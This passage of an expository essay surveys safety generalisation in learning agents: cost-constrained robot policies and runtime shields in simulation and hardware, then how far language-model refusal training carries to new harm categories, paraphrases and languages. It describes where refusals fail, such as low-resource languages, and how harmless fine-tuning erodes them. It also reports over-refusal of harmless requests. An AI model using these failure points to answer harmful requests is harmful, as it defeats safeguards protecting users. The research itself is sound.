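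$$J_c + w(a + bJ_c) \le d, \qquad \text{which is the same as} \qquad J_c \le \frac{d - wa}{1 + wb}.$$

With $d = 25$, $w = 1$, $a = 5$ and $b = 1$, the limit falls from 25 to 10. The agent would drive more safely, but the designers could have achieved the same effect by lowering the limit themselves, which requires no recognition of new hazards. This equivalence holds only if the score rises linearly with the true cost, so it doesn't prove that the score adds nothing.

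### Agents that read their costs while they work

A different approach lets the agent learn about a hazard after deployment. In safe in-context reinforcement learning, the network's weights stay frozen, but its input includes a record of its past observations, actions, rewards and penalties, including those from earlier episodes. Training on many environments teaches it to use this record. The diabetes policies couldn't adjust in this way because they received only the current readings.

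Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained such agents with a method called SCARED. The user sets a cost limit $d$ for each episode, and the policy maximizes

$$\sum_{k} J_{r,k}(\pi) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{k} \big(J_{c,k}(\pi) - d\big)_+,$$

where $J_{r,k}$ and $J_{c,k}$ are the expected reward and cost of the $k$th episode in a new environment. Because the second sum counts only the excess, a cheap tenth episode can't make up for an expensive first one. The algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ according to the worst episode. The agent also receives the limit as an input, so a user can make it more or less cautious without retraining.

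In one test, the agent crosses a 9 by 9 grid with 25 obstacles and observes only its own position. It receives a penalty of 1 for each step onto an obstacle. The obstacles and the goal were usually near the centre during training, where the agent starts, but usually near the edges in the test. A policy that had only learned where obstacles tend to be would do badly. Moeini and colleagues used a similar shift with the Point and Car robots, without their distance sensors.

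The agents' rewards rose and their costs fell over successive episodes in all of these environments, and nearly every episode stayed within the requested limit. A policy trained to imitate the learning histories of other algorithms adapted more slowly on the grid. With Point and Car, its rewards improved but its costs didn't fall. Reinforcement learning with a penalty on cost had therefore taught the agents to adapt to new costs, even in unfamiliar environments.

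### Checking actions against the remaining budget

Even a policy that takes its cost limit as an input may choose an action that will exceed it. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, added a runtime shield to SCARED. Several networks, trained beforehand, predict the future cost of each candidate action from the agent's history, and the shield uses the highest prediction, $\hat{Q}(a)$. If $B$ is the part of the cost limit that the agent hasn't yet spent, the shield multiplies the weight of each action by

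$$\exp\!\big(-(\hat{Q}(a) - B)_+\big).$$

An action within the budget keeps its full weight, and one predicted to overspend by 2 keeps about 14 percent.

On the grid, the shield raised the average reward per episode from 0.62 to 0.90 and cut the average cost from 1.66 to 0.87. With Point and Car, the shielded agent at first incurred more cost than SCARED alone. It incurred less only from the third episode with Point and the second with Car. Its predictions depend on the history, and the first episode provides little. In a running task with unfamiliar speed limits, the shield reduced cost by 81 percent but also reward by 39 percent. Kwon and colleagues think poor predictions of the robot's movement made it too cautious in this task.

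They also prove a bound on how much the safety margin can shrink in one step. If the chosen action leaves a margin $m = B - \hat{Q}(a)$, the next state has a margin of at least $m$ minus two error terms, one for the cost estimate and one for the predicted next state. The bound doesn't guarantee that the whole episode stays within the limit, because the shield can choose an action with a negative margin and its networks may make larger errors in an environment unlike those used in training.

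### Why the agent has to touch the hazard first

Suppose that a cell in the grid contains a hazard that the agent can't recognize, and compare this grid with one that is identical except that the cell is harmless. Until the agent enters the cell, it receives the same inputs in both grids, so it has the same probability $p$ of entering the cell for the first time. Better training can reduce $p$ only by making the agent avoid the harmless cell too.

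The agent therefore needs at least one contact to learn about such a hazard, and usually several when there are many hazards. If the 25 obstacles were spread evenly over the 81 cells, a route through four unexplored cells would have about a 23 percent chance of avoiding them all. One contact may reveal more than one hazard if the agent has learned that obstacles come in clusters, or if it can see that two objects look alike.

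This affects how designers should interpret a cost limit. If each contact adds 1 to the cost, a limit of 10 allows some exploration but a limit of zero allows none. Kwon and colleagues found that the shielded agent exceeded its limit mainly when the limit was close to zero. They attribute this to small prediction errors, but even perfect predictions from the available history wouldn't prevent the first contact. An agent can learn from bumping into a box, but a fall down a staircase may leave it without another episode in which to apply what it learned.

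The method saves designers from retraining the agent for each new hazard, but something still has to detect the harm. In these experiments, the simulator sent the agent a cost signal for every contact during the test, just as it had in training. A robot that enters a chemical spill will learn to avoid the spill only if a sensor or person registers the harm and sends the robot a cost signal. If the designers never thought of spills, there may be no such signal, and the robot's record will show no harm. Moeini and colleagues state that their method needs available cost signals and doesn't remove the risk from hazards that nobody has modelled.

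## Does avoidance learned in simulation carry over to physical robots?

Robots that learn by trial and error usually train in a simulator, where collisions cause no damage and the software registers every contact. The learned policy then controls a physical robot that differs from the simulated one in ways nobody has fully measured. The penalized hazards may still be present, but their appearance, the robot's dynamics and the sensor readings all change at once.

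### Small errors near a hazard

Contact is especially hard to simulate. Physics engines typically treat a foot on the floor as two rigid bodies with a friction coefficient, but a rubber sole on carpet bends, sticks and slips. A real robot's sensor readings are noisy and some milliseconds old, and its sensors can miss some surfaces, such as glass. Its motors also take time to respond. If it steers by camera, its images include shadows and reflections that the simulator didn't render.

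Such errors may reduce reward only slightly and still cause many more violations, because constrained training favours short routes that pass close to the hazard. Suppose a robot drives five metres and passes a pillar halfway, with a planned clearance of 5 centimetres. In simulation, its sideways position at the pillar has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, so it touches the pillar in about 0.6 percent of runs if the errors are normally distributed. If the errors are twice as large on the real robot, it touches the pillar in about 10.6 percent of runs, or 17 times as often. The reward hardly changes, because a sideways error of 4 centimetres lengthens the route by less than a millimetre.

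### Domain randomization

The usual remedy is domain randomization. The software draws new values for the simulator's parameters in each training episode, so the policy has to work on a whole range of simulated robots. If $\xi$ stands for the parameters and $p$ for the distribution they come from, the constrained problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J_r(\pi,\xi)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J_c(\pi,\xi)\big] \le d.$$

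*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) gives a typical list of variations for a simulated Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. The simulation varies masses, inertias, contact parameters, and joint and motor properties. It also adds noise to the sensor readings, delays the robot's actions, drops some joint signals, changes the starting pose and pushes the robot.

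If the real robot's parameters lie within the randomized range, the policy has at least trained on similar conditions. But the cost limit applies only to the average cost across that range, so a policy can satisfy it and still be unsafe on the few slippery floors. Under a stricter limit, a robot that can't detect how slippery the floor is must keep the distance that is safe on ice everywhere, which wastes a lot of room on carpet.

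Domain randomization doesn't guarantee that avoidance will work outside the randomized range. It also can't add a kind of hazard that the simulator lacks. Varying friction, mass and delay won't produce a glass door or a trailing cable, so the policy is never penalized for hitting one.

A comparison in the Go2 experiments fits this account. The baseline policy, trained by PPO with the randomization described above, had practised recovering from pushes, but the listed randomizations don't include random errors in its motor commands. In the tests, its success rate fell gradually as pushes became more frequent but collapsed at even low rates of command noise. The two disturbances were not matched for severity, however, so some of the difference may reflect harsher noise.

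### Predicting a fall half a second ahead

Ju and colleagues wanted to make the Go2 safer under such shifts. Because a legged robot often falls several steps after the stumble that caused the fall, they trained a safety critic, a network that predicts whether the robot will stay up for the next $H$ time steps. They label each recorded moment 1 if no fall follows within $H$ steps and 0 otherwise, and give imminent falls more weight in training. Falls become rare as the policy improves, and the critic might lose its ability to recognize them, so the team stores unsafe moments separately and keeps replaying them during training.

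The critic then drives a runtime shield. Its gradient $a$ shows which change in the motor commands would raise predicted safety fastest. If the policy's action $u_0$ falls short of the required level $c$, the shield replaces it with

$$u = u_0 + \frac{\big(c - a^{\top}u_0\big)_+}{\|a\|^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda}\;a,$$

where $\sigma$ is the disagreement among five separately trained critics and $\lambda$ penalizes leaving the requirement partly unmet. Disagreement makes the correction smaller, so the shield pushes less firmly where its critics are unsure. With $\lambda$ at 1,000, this matters only when the gradient is small.

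The policy was trained on flat ground. On uneven ground with stronger pushes, the shielded robot stayed up more often than the PPO baseline, whether or not the baseline had a simpler shield that looked one step ahead. Looking 25 steps ahead (half a second) worked best. At 50 steps, the critic became too cautious and success tended to fall. Training also included a term that pulled the policy towards the corrected actions, so the policy itself may have learned some caution. But the shield stayed on during the tests, so the results can't separate the policy's effect from the shield's.

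The critic's own predictions got worse on unfamiliar ground. The share of unsafe episodes that it classed as safe rose from 8.0 percent on flat terrain to 17.6 percent on uneven terrain, and its average warning time fell from 30 steps to 25. (These error rates are hard to square with the paper's overall accuracy of about 60 percent, which implies far more mistakes, so I would trust the direction more than the values.)

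A second version of the critic predicted the next state using the simulator's standard dynamics. On uneven ground with strong pushes, its safety estimate at one point dropped to about 0.5, although the state that actually followed scored close to 1. The shield then made corrections the robot didn't need. The same thing could happen on a real robot whose dynamics differ from the model's.

The paper calls its tests "sim-to-sim" shifts, but it describes changes to terrain, noise and pushes, not to the physics engine. That makes them weaker evidence than a hardware trial. The experimenters chose every shift from conditions the simulator could already represent. If the simulator models how a foot slides on wet tiles incorrectly, training and testing share the same error, so the test won't penalize the policy for relying on it. A hardware trial would also expose the policy to differences from the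 simulator that nobody anticipated.

### Earlier work with legged robots

Before 2025, the best-known attempts to make learned legged locomotion safe added a second policy. *Agile But Safe* (2024) trained an agile policy for a fast-moving robot with rewards that discouraged collisions. The policy learned some avoidance, but the paper states that this didn't ensure safety. Another network therefore estimates a reach-avoid value, which predicts whether the robot will reach its goal without a collision.

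The usual reach-avoid value measures whether any sequence of actions would succeed. *Agile But Safe* estimates only whether its own agile policy would succeed, which is easier to learn because a network can be trained on recorded runs of that policy. The network receives a reduced set of inputs, such as the robot's velocity and the goal's position, to make overfitting less likely. When it predicts failure, a recovery policy can take over. A collision-free run is therefore partly due to the recovery policy and doesn't measure how well the collision penalty transferred.

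The same applies to the indoor navigation system that Hsu, Ren and colleagues tested on a real four-legged robot in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (2022). One policy learned from task reward, and a backup policy learned to avoid obstacles. They added a "Lab" stage between the first simulator and the real world, with more realistic conditions and stricter safety requirements. In this stage, the backup policy overrode risky moves while the robot explored. The override stayed on for the hardware tests in ten real indoor spaces, where obstacles were again the hazard.

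*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* derives lower bounds of 70 to 90 percent on expected performance and safety in unseen environments. These bounds assume that the new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments, which needs to be checked for real rooms. Ten rooms are too few to check this closely, because even if the robot avoided collisions in all ten, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the share of rooms where it fails would be about 26 percent.

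### SafeVLA in unfamiliar colours and light

More recent work trains the policy itself to respect constraints and then runs it without a backup. *SafeVLA* (2025) did this for a vision-language-action model controlling a wheeled robot with an arm, which navigates and fetches objects in simulated homes. *SafeVLA* first provokes a variety of unsafe behaviours, then trains the model using a constrained Markov decision process that assigns a cost to violations. The costs cover five classes of hazard: corners, blind spots, fragile objects, dangerous equipment and places labelled critical.

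*SafeVLA* reports that the cost of violations fell by 83.58 percent while task performance rose by 3.85 percent. It also claims that the learned constraints generalize to unseen scenarios, including changed conditions and new tasks.

Results were less favourable in an independent test of changes in appearance. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) trained policies with SafeVLA's method and with their own, froze them, and then tested them with recoloured obstacles or scenes, changed lighting, or both. The table shows the average safety cost per episode. TurtleBot is a small wheeled robot, and Stretch is the robot from the SafeVLA experiments.

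| Task and method | Familiar | New colours | New lighting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot navigation, SafeVLA | 14.6 | 22.6 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| TurtleBot navigation, ShieldVLA | 6.9 | 7.8 | 5.7 | 10.7 |
| Stretch navigation, SafeVLA | 1.82 | 3.42 | 2.33 | 3.27 |
| Stretch navigation, ShieldVLA | 1.44 | 1.17 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Stretch fetching, SafeVLA | 8.98 | 15.1 | 8.33 | 12.66 |
| Stretch fetching, ShieldVLA | 5.50 | 6.20 | 6.33 | 7.18 |

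In Stretch navigation, new colours nearly doubled the safety cost of SafeVLA's method, while its success rate fell only from 59 to 54 percent. An episode counts as a success here only if it contains no violations, so either a few newly unsafe episodes had very high costs or the episodes that were already unsafe got worse. The hazards' locations and the harm they did were unchanged, so the policy's caution presumably depended partly on their colour.

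ShieldVLA replaces the running total of cost with a measure of the worst moment. Let $\ell(s)$ be a safety margin that is positive in safe states and negative in violations. The safety value of a state is

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{t\ge 0}\;\gamma^t\,\ell(s_t),$$

where $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts later moments. If $V(s)$ is negative, the robot will eventually break the constraint whatever it does. A critic learns to estimate this value for each action. Where the critic considers the policy's action safe, training improves task reward alone; elsewhere it improves safety alone. The margins come from a pretrained vision-language model that rates camera frames on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is.

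Tayal and Nambi attribute the results under new colours and lighting to the critic, which they say becomes more cautious in unfamiliar scenes and steers the policy into recovery sooner. That doesn't fit their own description of the method, in which the critic acts only during training and the finished policy runs without it. More plausibly, the policy learned different visual features, perhaps because the vision-language model rates distance and contact regardless of an obstacle's colour, but nobody has tested this.

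An ablation on the TurtleBot suggests that the cost signal mattered more for safety than the rule for switching between reward and safety. With the same critic but an ordinary penalty, the cost was 7.80, just over half the 14.6 of SafeVLA's method. The switching rule lowered it only to 6.90, though it raised success from 33 to 54 percent. The paper's headline figure, a 57 percent lower cost than SafeVLA's, looks somewhat high, since averaging the reductions in its five environments gives about 47 percent.

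All of these tests took place in simulators, and Tayal and Nambi name physical robots as a next step.

### A box in front of a real arm

*SafeDojo* (2026) provides the most direct evidence from hardware. The researchers trained several policies from the same starting model and ran them on Franka arms, a common type of research robot. The tasks included putting a bowl on a plate, putting bread into a toaster and stacking blocks with two arms. In every trial, a box stood in the arm's natural path.

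SafeDojo trains a robot policy inside a video model, a network that predicts the camera images a sequence of movements would produce. For each group of simulated tasks, the experimenters recorded 1,500 attempts, half of them with collisions, and used these to train the video model and a second network that estimates the probability of contact at each step. The policy then tries out movements in the predicted video. Each attempt's risk score is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and a multiplier rises whenever this score exceeds 0.2. All collision examples came from simulation. For the real arms, the experimenters added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task.

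Each method had ten trials on each of the five tasks.

| Method | Cost for contact in training | Tasks completed (of 50) | Completed without touching the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | No | 10 | 5 |
| PPO on task reward | No | 18 | 7 |
| WoVR (practises in a video model) | No | 33 | 11 |
| SafeVLA's method | Yes | 20 | 18 |
| SafeDojo | Yes | 38 | 35 |
| AEGIS (runtime filter) | No | 9 | 8 |

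Avoidance learned from simulated collisions did carry over to a physical arm. The comparison between PPO and SafeVLA's method comes close to isolating the penalty's effect, because both policies began from the same model and only SafeVLA's was penalized for contact. They completed about the same number of tasks, but the PPO policy touched the box in 11 of its 18 completed tasks and the SafeVLA policy in 2 of 20. WoVR and SafeDojo, which both trained in a video model, differed in the same way, with contact in 22 of 33 completed tasks for WoVR and 3 of 38 for SafeDojo. With only ten trials per task the rates are rough, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance.

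The figures exclude contact during failed attempts, and SafeVLA's method had 30 of those. The collision-free demonstrations may also have contributed to the avoidance, although supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations alone produced much less of it. The trials changed the physics and appearance, but not the kind of hazard. A box is a solid, stationary object that the arm has to go around, and the simulator had penalized hitting such objects.

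On hardware, SafeDojo outperformed SafeVLA's method almost entirely because it was better at completing tasks. It completed nearly twice as many, but both policies avoided the box in about nine of every ten tasks they completed. The simulation results look similar. When obstacles stood near the target object, as in training, SafeDojo completed 53.3 percent of tasks without a collision and SafeVLA's method completed 45.0 percent. When obstacles stood further along the arm's path, a placement no policy had trained with, the rates were nearly equal at 49.6 and 49.5 percent.

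In simulation, averaged over the 16 tasks, SafeVLA's method raised the share of collision-free episodes over plain PPO by 9.9 percentage points with obstacles in familiar positions (from 61.4% to 71.3%) and by 5.5 points with obstacles in new positions (from 70.4% to 75.9%). It is unclear whether the penalty lost any of its effect in the new positions, because they were easier to begin with and about 50 episodes per task are too few to tell the two gains apart.

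On one task, SafeDojo's chosen policy had an average predicted cost of 0.101 in imagination, half the limit, but the arm touched the obstacle in 28 percent of the simulated test episodes. The paper says that the predicted cost doesn't show that the policy satisfies the constraint in deployment.

Some researchers prefer to enforce safety while the robot runs. *VLSA* (2025), which introduced AEGIS, argues that training like SafeVLA's treats safety as a soft penalty and leaves behaviour dependent on the model's outputs. The simulated tests support this to a degree: with AEGIS, 81.5 percent of episodes in the familiar positions were collision-free, against 71.3 percent for SafeVLA's method. But AEGIS interfered with the task, and the arm finished only 9 of 50 tasks on hardware. The guard in EnvTrap's robot trials reduced success far less, which suggests that the loss comes from AEGIS's filter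 rather than from runtime checks in general.

### Hazards the trials didn't count

SafeDojo's trials on the real arms counted only contact with the box. An arm can avoid the box and still press too hard on a shelf, tip a full cup or knock over something else. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from a different group than SafeVLA, recorded eight such problems in existing simulated tasks. An episode is unsafe if, for example, the contact force exceeds 200 newtons, an object that isn't part of the task moves more than 5 millimetres, or the arm hits itself. The checks apply only where they make sense, so a robot that has to tilt a bottle into a wine rack doesn't lose points for tilting it.

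Fifteen of the tested policies completed more than 90 percent of their tabletop tasks, but 18 to 28 percent of their episodes were unsafe. In simulated kitchens, between 38 and 56 percent of successful episodes contained a violation. More capable policies weren't reliably safer. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than the older OpenVLA-7B but was safe in 72.0 percent of episodes, compared with 77.4 percent for OpenVLA-7B. In a small pilot, a physical SO-101 arm also completed some tasks unsafely.

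Fan and colleagues left the original tasks unchanged, so these rates describe how policies behave in standard conditions, not whether avoidance survives a shift. In a case study, they then used the safety labels to train the model π0.5 with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour the better of two attempts. The share of safe episodes on one group of tasks rose from 85.0 to 90.8 percent. This gain covers only hazards the simulator could measure, and it would need further signals to detect closeness to people, heat damage or spilled liquid. The simulated scenes also contain no people, so a penalty for bumping into someone would never have applied.

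## Does refusal training cover harms, wordings and languages outside its data?

Developers of language models, like designers of robots, can train only on the hazards they think to include. A company may collect many thousands of harmful requests for refusal training, but users will send requests that involve harms, wordings or languages that the collection lacks.

### From an example to a weight update

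In supervised fine-tuning, a person or another model writes a suitable refusal for each harmful request, and training raises the probability that the model will produce it. For a request $x$ and a refusal made of the words $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training minimizes

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. The model writes no answers of its own at this stage, so it never incurs a penalty for a harmful one. Harmful answers become less likely only because the refusal takes up more of the probability.

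Reinforcement learning adds the penalty. Raters compare pairs of replies to the same request, and a second network, the preference model, learns a score $R$ that predicts which reply they will prefer. The language model then writes its own replies, and each reply $y$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\big(R(x,y)-\bar R\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $\bar R$ is the average score and $\eta$ the step size. If the model complies with a harmful request and the reply scores below average, the update makes that reply less likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Fan and colleagues used on a robot policy, skips the preference model. It works from the pairs themselves and raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, so it also pushes against harmful replies.

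As with pillars and carts, refusal can extend to a new request only through features that it shares with the old ones.

### More ability than safety data

In 2023, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed an influential explanation for gaps in refusal, which they called mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers a much wider range of content than safety training does, so a model can be able to answer kinds of requests that its safety data didn't include.

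If this is right, the model is most dangerous where it has little safety data but is still competent. Where it is incompetent, it may fail to refuse but still give no useful help. Counting refusals can then give different results from counting harmful answers, as it does for some languages.

### Harm categories left out of training

The cleanest test is to remove one category of harm from the safety data and then measure refusal on that category. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) did this with LLaVA, a model that takes images as well as text, by leaving privacy examples out of the fine-tuning data. The share of harmful privacy requests that succeeded still fell to zero.

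This result is encouraging, but it covers only one category and one older model, which was trained with supervised fine-tuning and no penalty. LLaVA also builds on a language model that may already have learned something about privacy. In the same work, text-only safety data was not enough for requests that included images. Changing the type of input seems to have been a bigger obstacle than leaving a category out of the training data.

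Categories also overlap. A request to find a stranger's home address is a privacy matter but may also be harassment, so a model could learn to refuse it from harassment examples. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) controls for this overlap in a different kind of experiment, which prunes (deletes) some of a model's weights. The researchers chose which weights to prune using requests from one category, then tested the model on requests from another, excluding any that belonged to both. They conclude that different types of harmful answer come from a shared mechanism.

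*C-ΔΘ* (2026) found a similar overlap by editing weights to increase refusal in one of five categories: crime, hate, health, legal matters or sexual content. Refusal was also high in the untargeted categories, most of all in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which were among the better-aligned models before the edit. Both experiments suggest that a model has a shared mechanism through which refusals could spread, but neither tests refusal training.

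Safety scores look less uniform across harms in finished products. *aiXamine* (2026), a test suite for commercial and open models, reports that xAI's Grok 3 scored above 90 in two categories of harm and below 70 in three others. It compares current safety training to overfitting, in which a model learns its training cases but not the general rule. The comparison may be right, but outsiders can't check it because they don't know which categories xAI trained on. A low score could also mean that the category is harder or that xAI permits more in it.

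### New wordings

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested wording and language together in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They built a dataset, MSafeTemp, from two existing sets of harmful requests, WildGuardMix and HarmBench. Each request has paraphrases, translations, and harmless versions that keep the sentence pattern but replace the dangerous content. A language model judged the replies.

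Paraphrases of requests based on WildGuardMix drew harmful answers more often than the main versions did in all seven models compared, by up to 3.7 percentage points. The HarmBench requests showed no such pattern. They are short and direct, so paraphrasing mostly leaves their framing unchanged, while the WildGuardMix requests have more elaborate framing that a paraphrase can alter.

A small difference in average failure rates can hide failures on different requests. Neuwinger and colleagues also replaced generic details with local ones, such as a group or event known in the country where the language is spoken, and kept the rest of the wording fixed. The two versions drew harmful answers about equally often, but fewer than half of the requests that drew one in either version did so in both.

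### Sixteen languages left out of training

The same collection includes one of the best held-out tests available. Neuwinger and colleagues trained models on requests in 44 languages and tested them in 60. They first used supervised fine-tuning on refusals and harmless answers, then applied DPO to pairs of each model's own replies. The training requests came from WildGuardMix and the test requests from HarmBench, so the test included new requests as well as new languages.

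The table shows the percentage of translated harmful requests that received a harmful answer. English is excluded.

| Model | Trained languages, before | Trained languages, after | Withheld languages, before | Withheld languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3 | 2.8 | 15.1 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the improvement carried over. These models had already been through their developers' safety training, so the experiment shows how far the effects of additional training spread, not how a model without safety training learns to refuse. It also can't separate the effect of DPO, which involves something like a penalty, from that of fine-tuning on written refusals.

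Results were weaker than average in some withheld languages. For Apertus, the rate fell only from 12.4 to 9.7 percent in Zulu and from 11.1 to 6.9 percent in Hausa. The other withheld languages averaged about 1.4 percent, close to the 1.1 percent for trained languages. Three African languages that were in the training data improved far more: Amharic fell from 31.8 to 1.3 percent, Yoruba from 26.7 to 1.2 and Swahili from 13.9 to 1.4. Direct training may therefore matter most in the languages where the model is weakest.

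Some of the gain in withheld languages is over-avoidance. After training, Llama refused 14.8 percent of the harmless twins in Irish, up from zero, and 16.4 percent in Icelandic, up from 8.3 percent.

Olmo's rate of harmful answers in Amharic rose from 5.8 to 23.1 percent after training, even though the training data included Amharic. Perhaps Olmo had written Amharic too poorly to give harmful help, and the harmless answers in the training data improved its Amharic. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the idea that a model's ability in a language can grow faster than its tendency to refuse.

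### Recognizing harm without refusing

Refusal often fails in languages with little text online. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three models in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The low-resource group contained Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The high-resource group contained English, Chinese, Japanese, Russian and six other European languages.

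| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource | Harmful requests refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Average | 87.9% | 43.9% |

A model might fail to refuse because it doesn't recognize the harm, or because it recognizes the harm and answers anyway. To find out which, Aziz and colleagues examined the model's activations, the numbers that pass through its layers. They averaged the activations for harmful requests in high-resource languages, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction $v$. The harmfulness score of a new request is then

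$$s(x) = h(x)^{\top} v,$$

where $h(x)$ is the model's activation at the last position of the request.

The score still separated harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages. In most of the 23 languages, a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85 percent of the time, including in some languages where the model seldom refused. But harmful requests scored lower overall in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Adding more of the direction $v$ to the activations increased refusals, and low-resource languages needed a larger addition.

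A model can recognize harmful requests and still fail to refuse them, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a model refuses a request when its harmfulness score exceeds 2, and that scores in each group have a standard deviation of 1. If harmful requests in English average 3.2, the model refuses 88 percent of them. If harmful requests in Khmer average 1.8, it refuses only 42 percent. Yet if harmless Khmer requests average 0, a harmful request outscores a harmless one 90 percent of the time. The model fails to refuse most harmful Khmer requests because the threshold is too high for that language.

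Aziz and colleagues corrected for this with a small classifier that uses the model's activations to determine whether to strengthen or weaken the tendency to refuse. The classifier uses 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from about 34 points in the untreated models to 54.5. The classifier works like a runtime shield and does not change the weights, so the model itself learns nothing further. The models still did not refuse some requests after the researchers added the refusal direction, so a misplaced threshold is only part of the problem.

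A model that fails to refuse a harmful request doesn't always give a harmful answer. Aziz and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about two thirds of harmful requests in low-resource languages, while Neuwinger and colleagues found that the same model gave harmful answers only 15 to 20 percent of the time in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba. The two studies used different requests and judges, but poor language skills probably explain part of the gap. In *AFRIGUARD*, a study of ten African languages, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found that models often failed to help with unsafe requests because their replies were linguistically inadequate. That protection would disappear as the models got better at the languages.

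English is not always the safest language. Translating the HarmBench requests from English raised the rate of harmful answers from 0 to 13.7 percent for Olmo-3.1-32B, but lowered it from 13.0 to 5.3 percent for Llama-3.3-70B.

### Refusal as a narrow output

One account attributes the fragility of refusal to the words that models learn to produce. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, gave two models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening accounted for about 1 percent of replies to harmless instructions and more than 20 percent of replies to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B's replies to harmful instructions began with the same phrase.

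Researchers suspected that a model learns a fixed refusal as it would learn any other fixed string. To test this, they fine-tuned a model to answer harmful requests in one of three ways: with a fixed refusal, with a fixed but unrelated sentence, or with a safe reply written for each request. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 training steps and also produced them for harmful requests held back from training. When the replies varied, it didn't converge on any single text.

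The sizes of the weight updates are consistent with this explanation. Before any training, the gradient norm at the model's output layer was 58.6 for the fixed refusal, 54.4 for the unrelated sentence and 7.3 for the request-specific replies. A fixed refusal requires a large change because it is far from what the model would naturally write. Zhang and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't separate the effect of relevance from that of length or familiarity.

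Further training can weaken a model's safety training, even when the new data is harmless. After safety training, the researchers trained the models on 10,000 harmless instructions and tested them on AdvBench, a separate set of harmful requests. Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful replies rose from 42 to 80 percent when its safety training had used fixed refusals, and from 35 to 61 percent when it had used replies that explained the harm in context. The protection from contextual replies lasted better, but much of it also disappeared.

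Those figures also bear on transfer, though the experiment wasn't designed to measure it. Fixed refusals carried over almost perfectly to held-back requests from the training collection, but in the larger experiment Llama still answered 42 percent of the AdvBench requests harmfully before any further training. The two set-ups differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but success on held-back requests from one collection seems to be a poor guide to success on another.

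### Harm and refusal as separate features

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured activations in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B at the end of the user's request and at the end of the formatting that follows it, just before the model replies. At each position, they calculated one average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered.

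They then looked at the model's mistakes. At the end of the request, the model represented harmful requests it wrongly answered much like the harmful ones it refused, and harmless requests it wrongly refused much like the harmless ones it answered. Just before the reply, it instead grouped requests by whether it was about to refuse. The model seemed to represent harm at the first position and its decision to refuse at the second.

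Zhao and colleagues also ran a causal test of whether the model uses these features, since resemblance alone doesn't establish that. They took harmless requests, such as how to turn off the lights in a room, and appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The model normally answers no. It tended to answer yes when they pushed its activations along the harmfulness direction, but still answered no when they pushed them along the refusal direction.

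The change to "yes" is the stronger evidence, because a general tendency to refuse would not produce it. The unchanged "no" is harder to interpret, since it could reflect either a judgement that the request is harmless or a reluctance to cooperate.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies more between categories of risk than the refusal direction does. A model may therefore need to link several representations of harm to one refusal response, and training on some categories could leave others weakly linked. This would explain why refusal training transfers only partly to new categories, even if the model represents the harms in them.

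The two accounts are compatible because Zhang and colleagues describe the model's reply as nearly constant once it has detected harm, while Zhao and colleagues describe how it detects harm and how that detection is linked to the reply. Zhao and colleagues also report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests hardly changed its internal representation of harm, which suggests that later training overwrites the refusal but not the recognition of harm.

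The two explanations call for different repairs. If the link is weak, recalibrating it should help, as it did for Aziz and colleagues. If the reply is too narrow, developers should change the replies they train on. An experiment could compare the explanations by training matched models, some on fixed replies and others on contextual ones, withholding the same categories and languages from all of them, and measuring harmfulness scores alongside refusals.

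### Reasoning from a written policy

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its o1 and o3 models, tries to give the model a rule instead of a collection of refusals. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the steps:

1. Each training request belongs to a safety category, such as privacy, with a written policy for that category.
2. A reasoning model receives the request together with the policy and an instruction to consult it before answering.
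3. Another model, which also has the policy, removes examples with unsafe answers.
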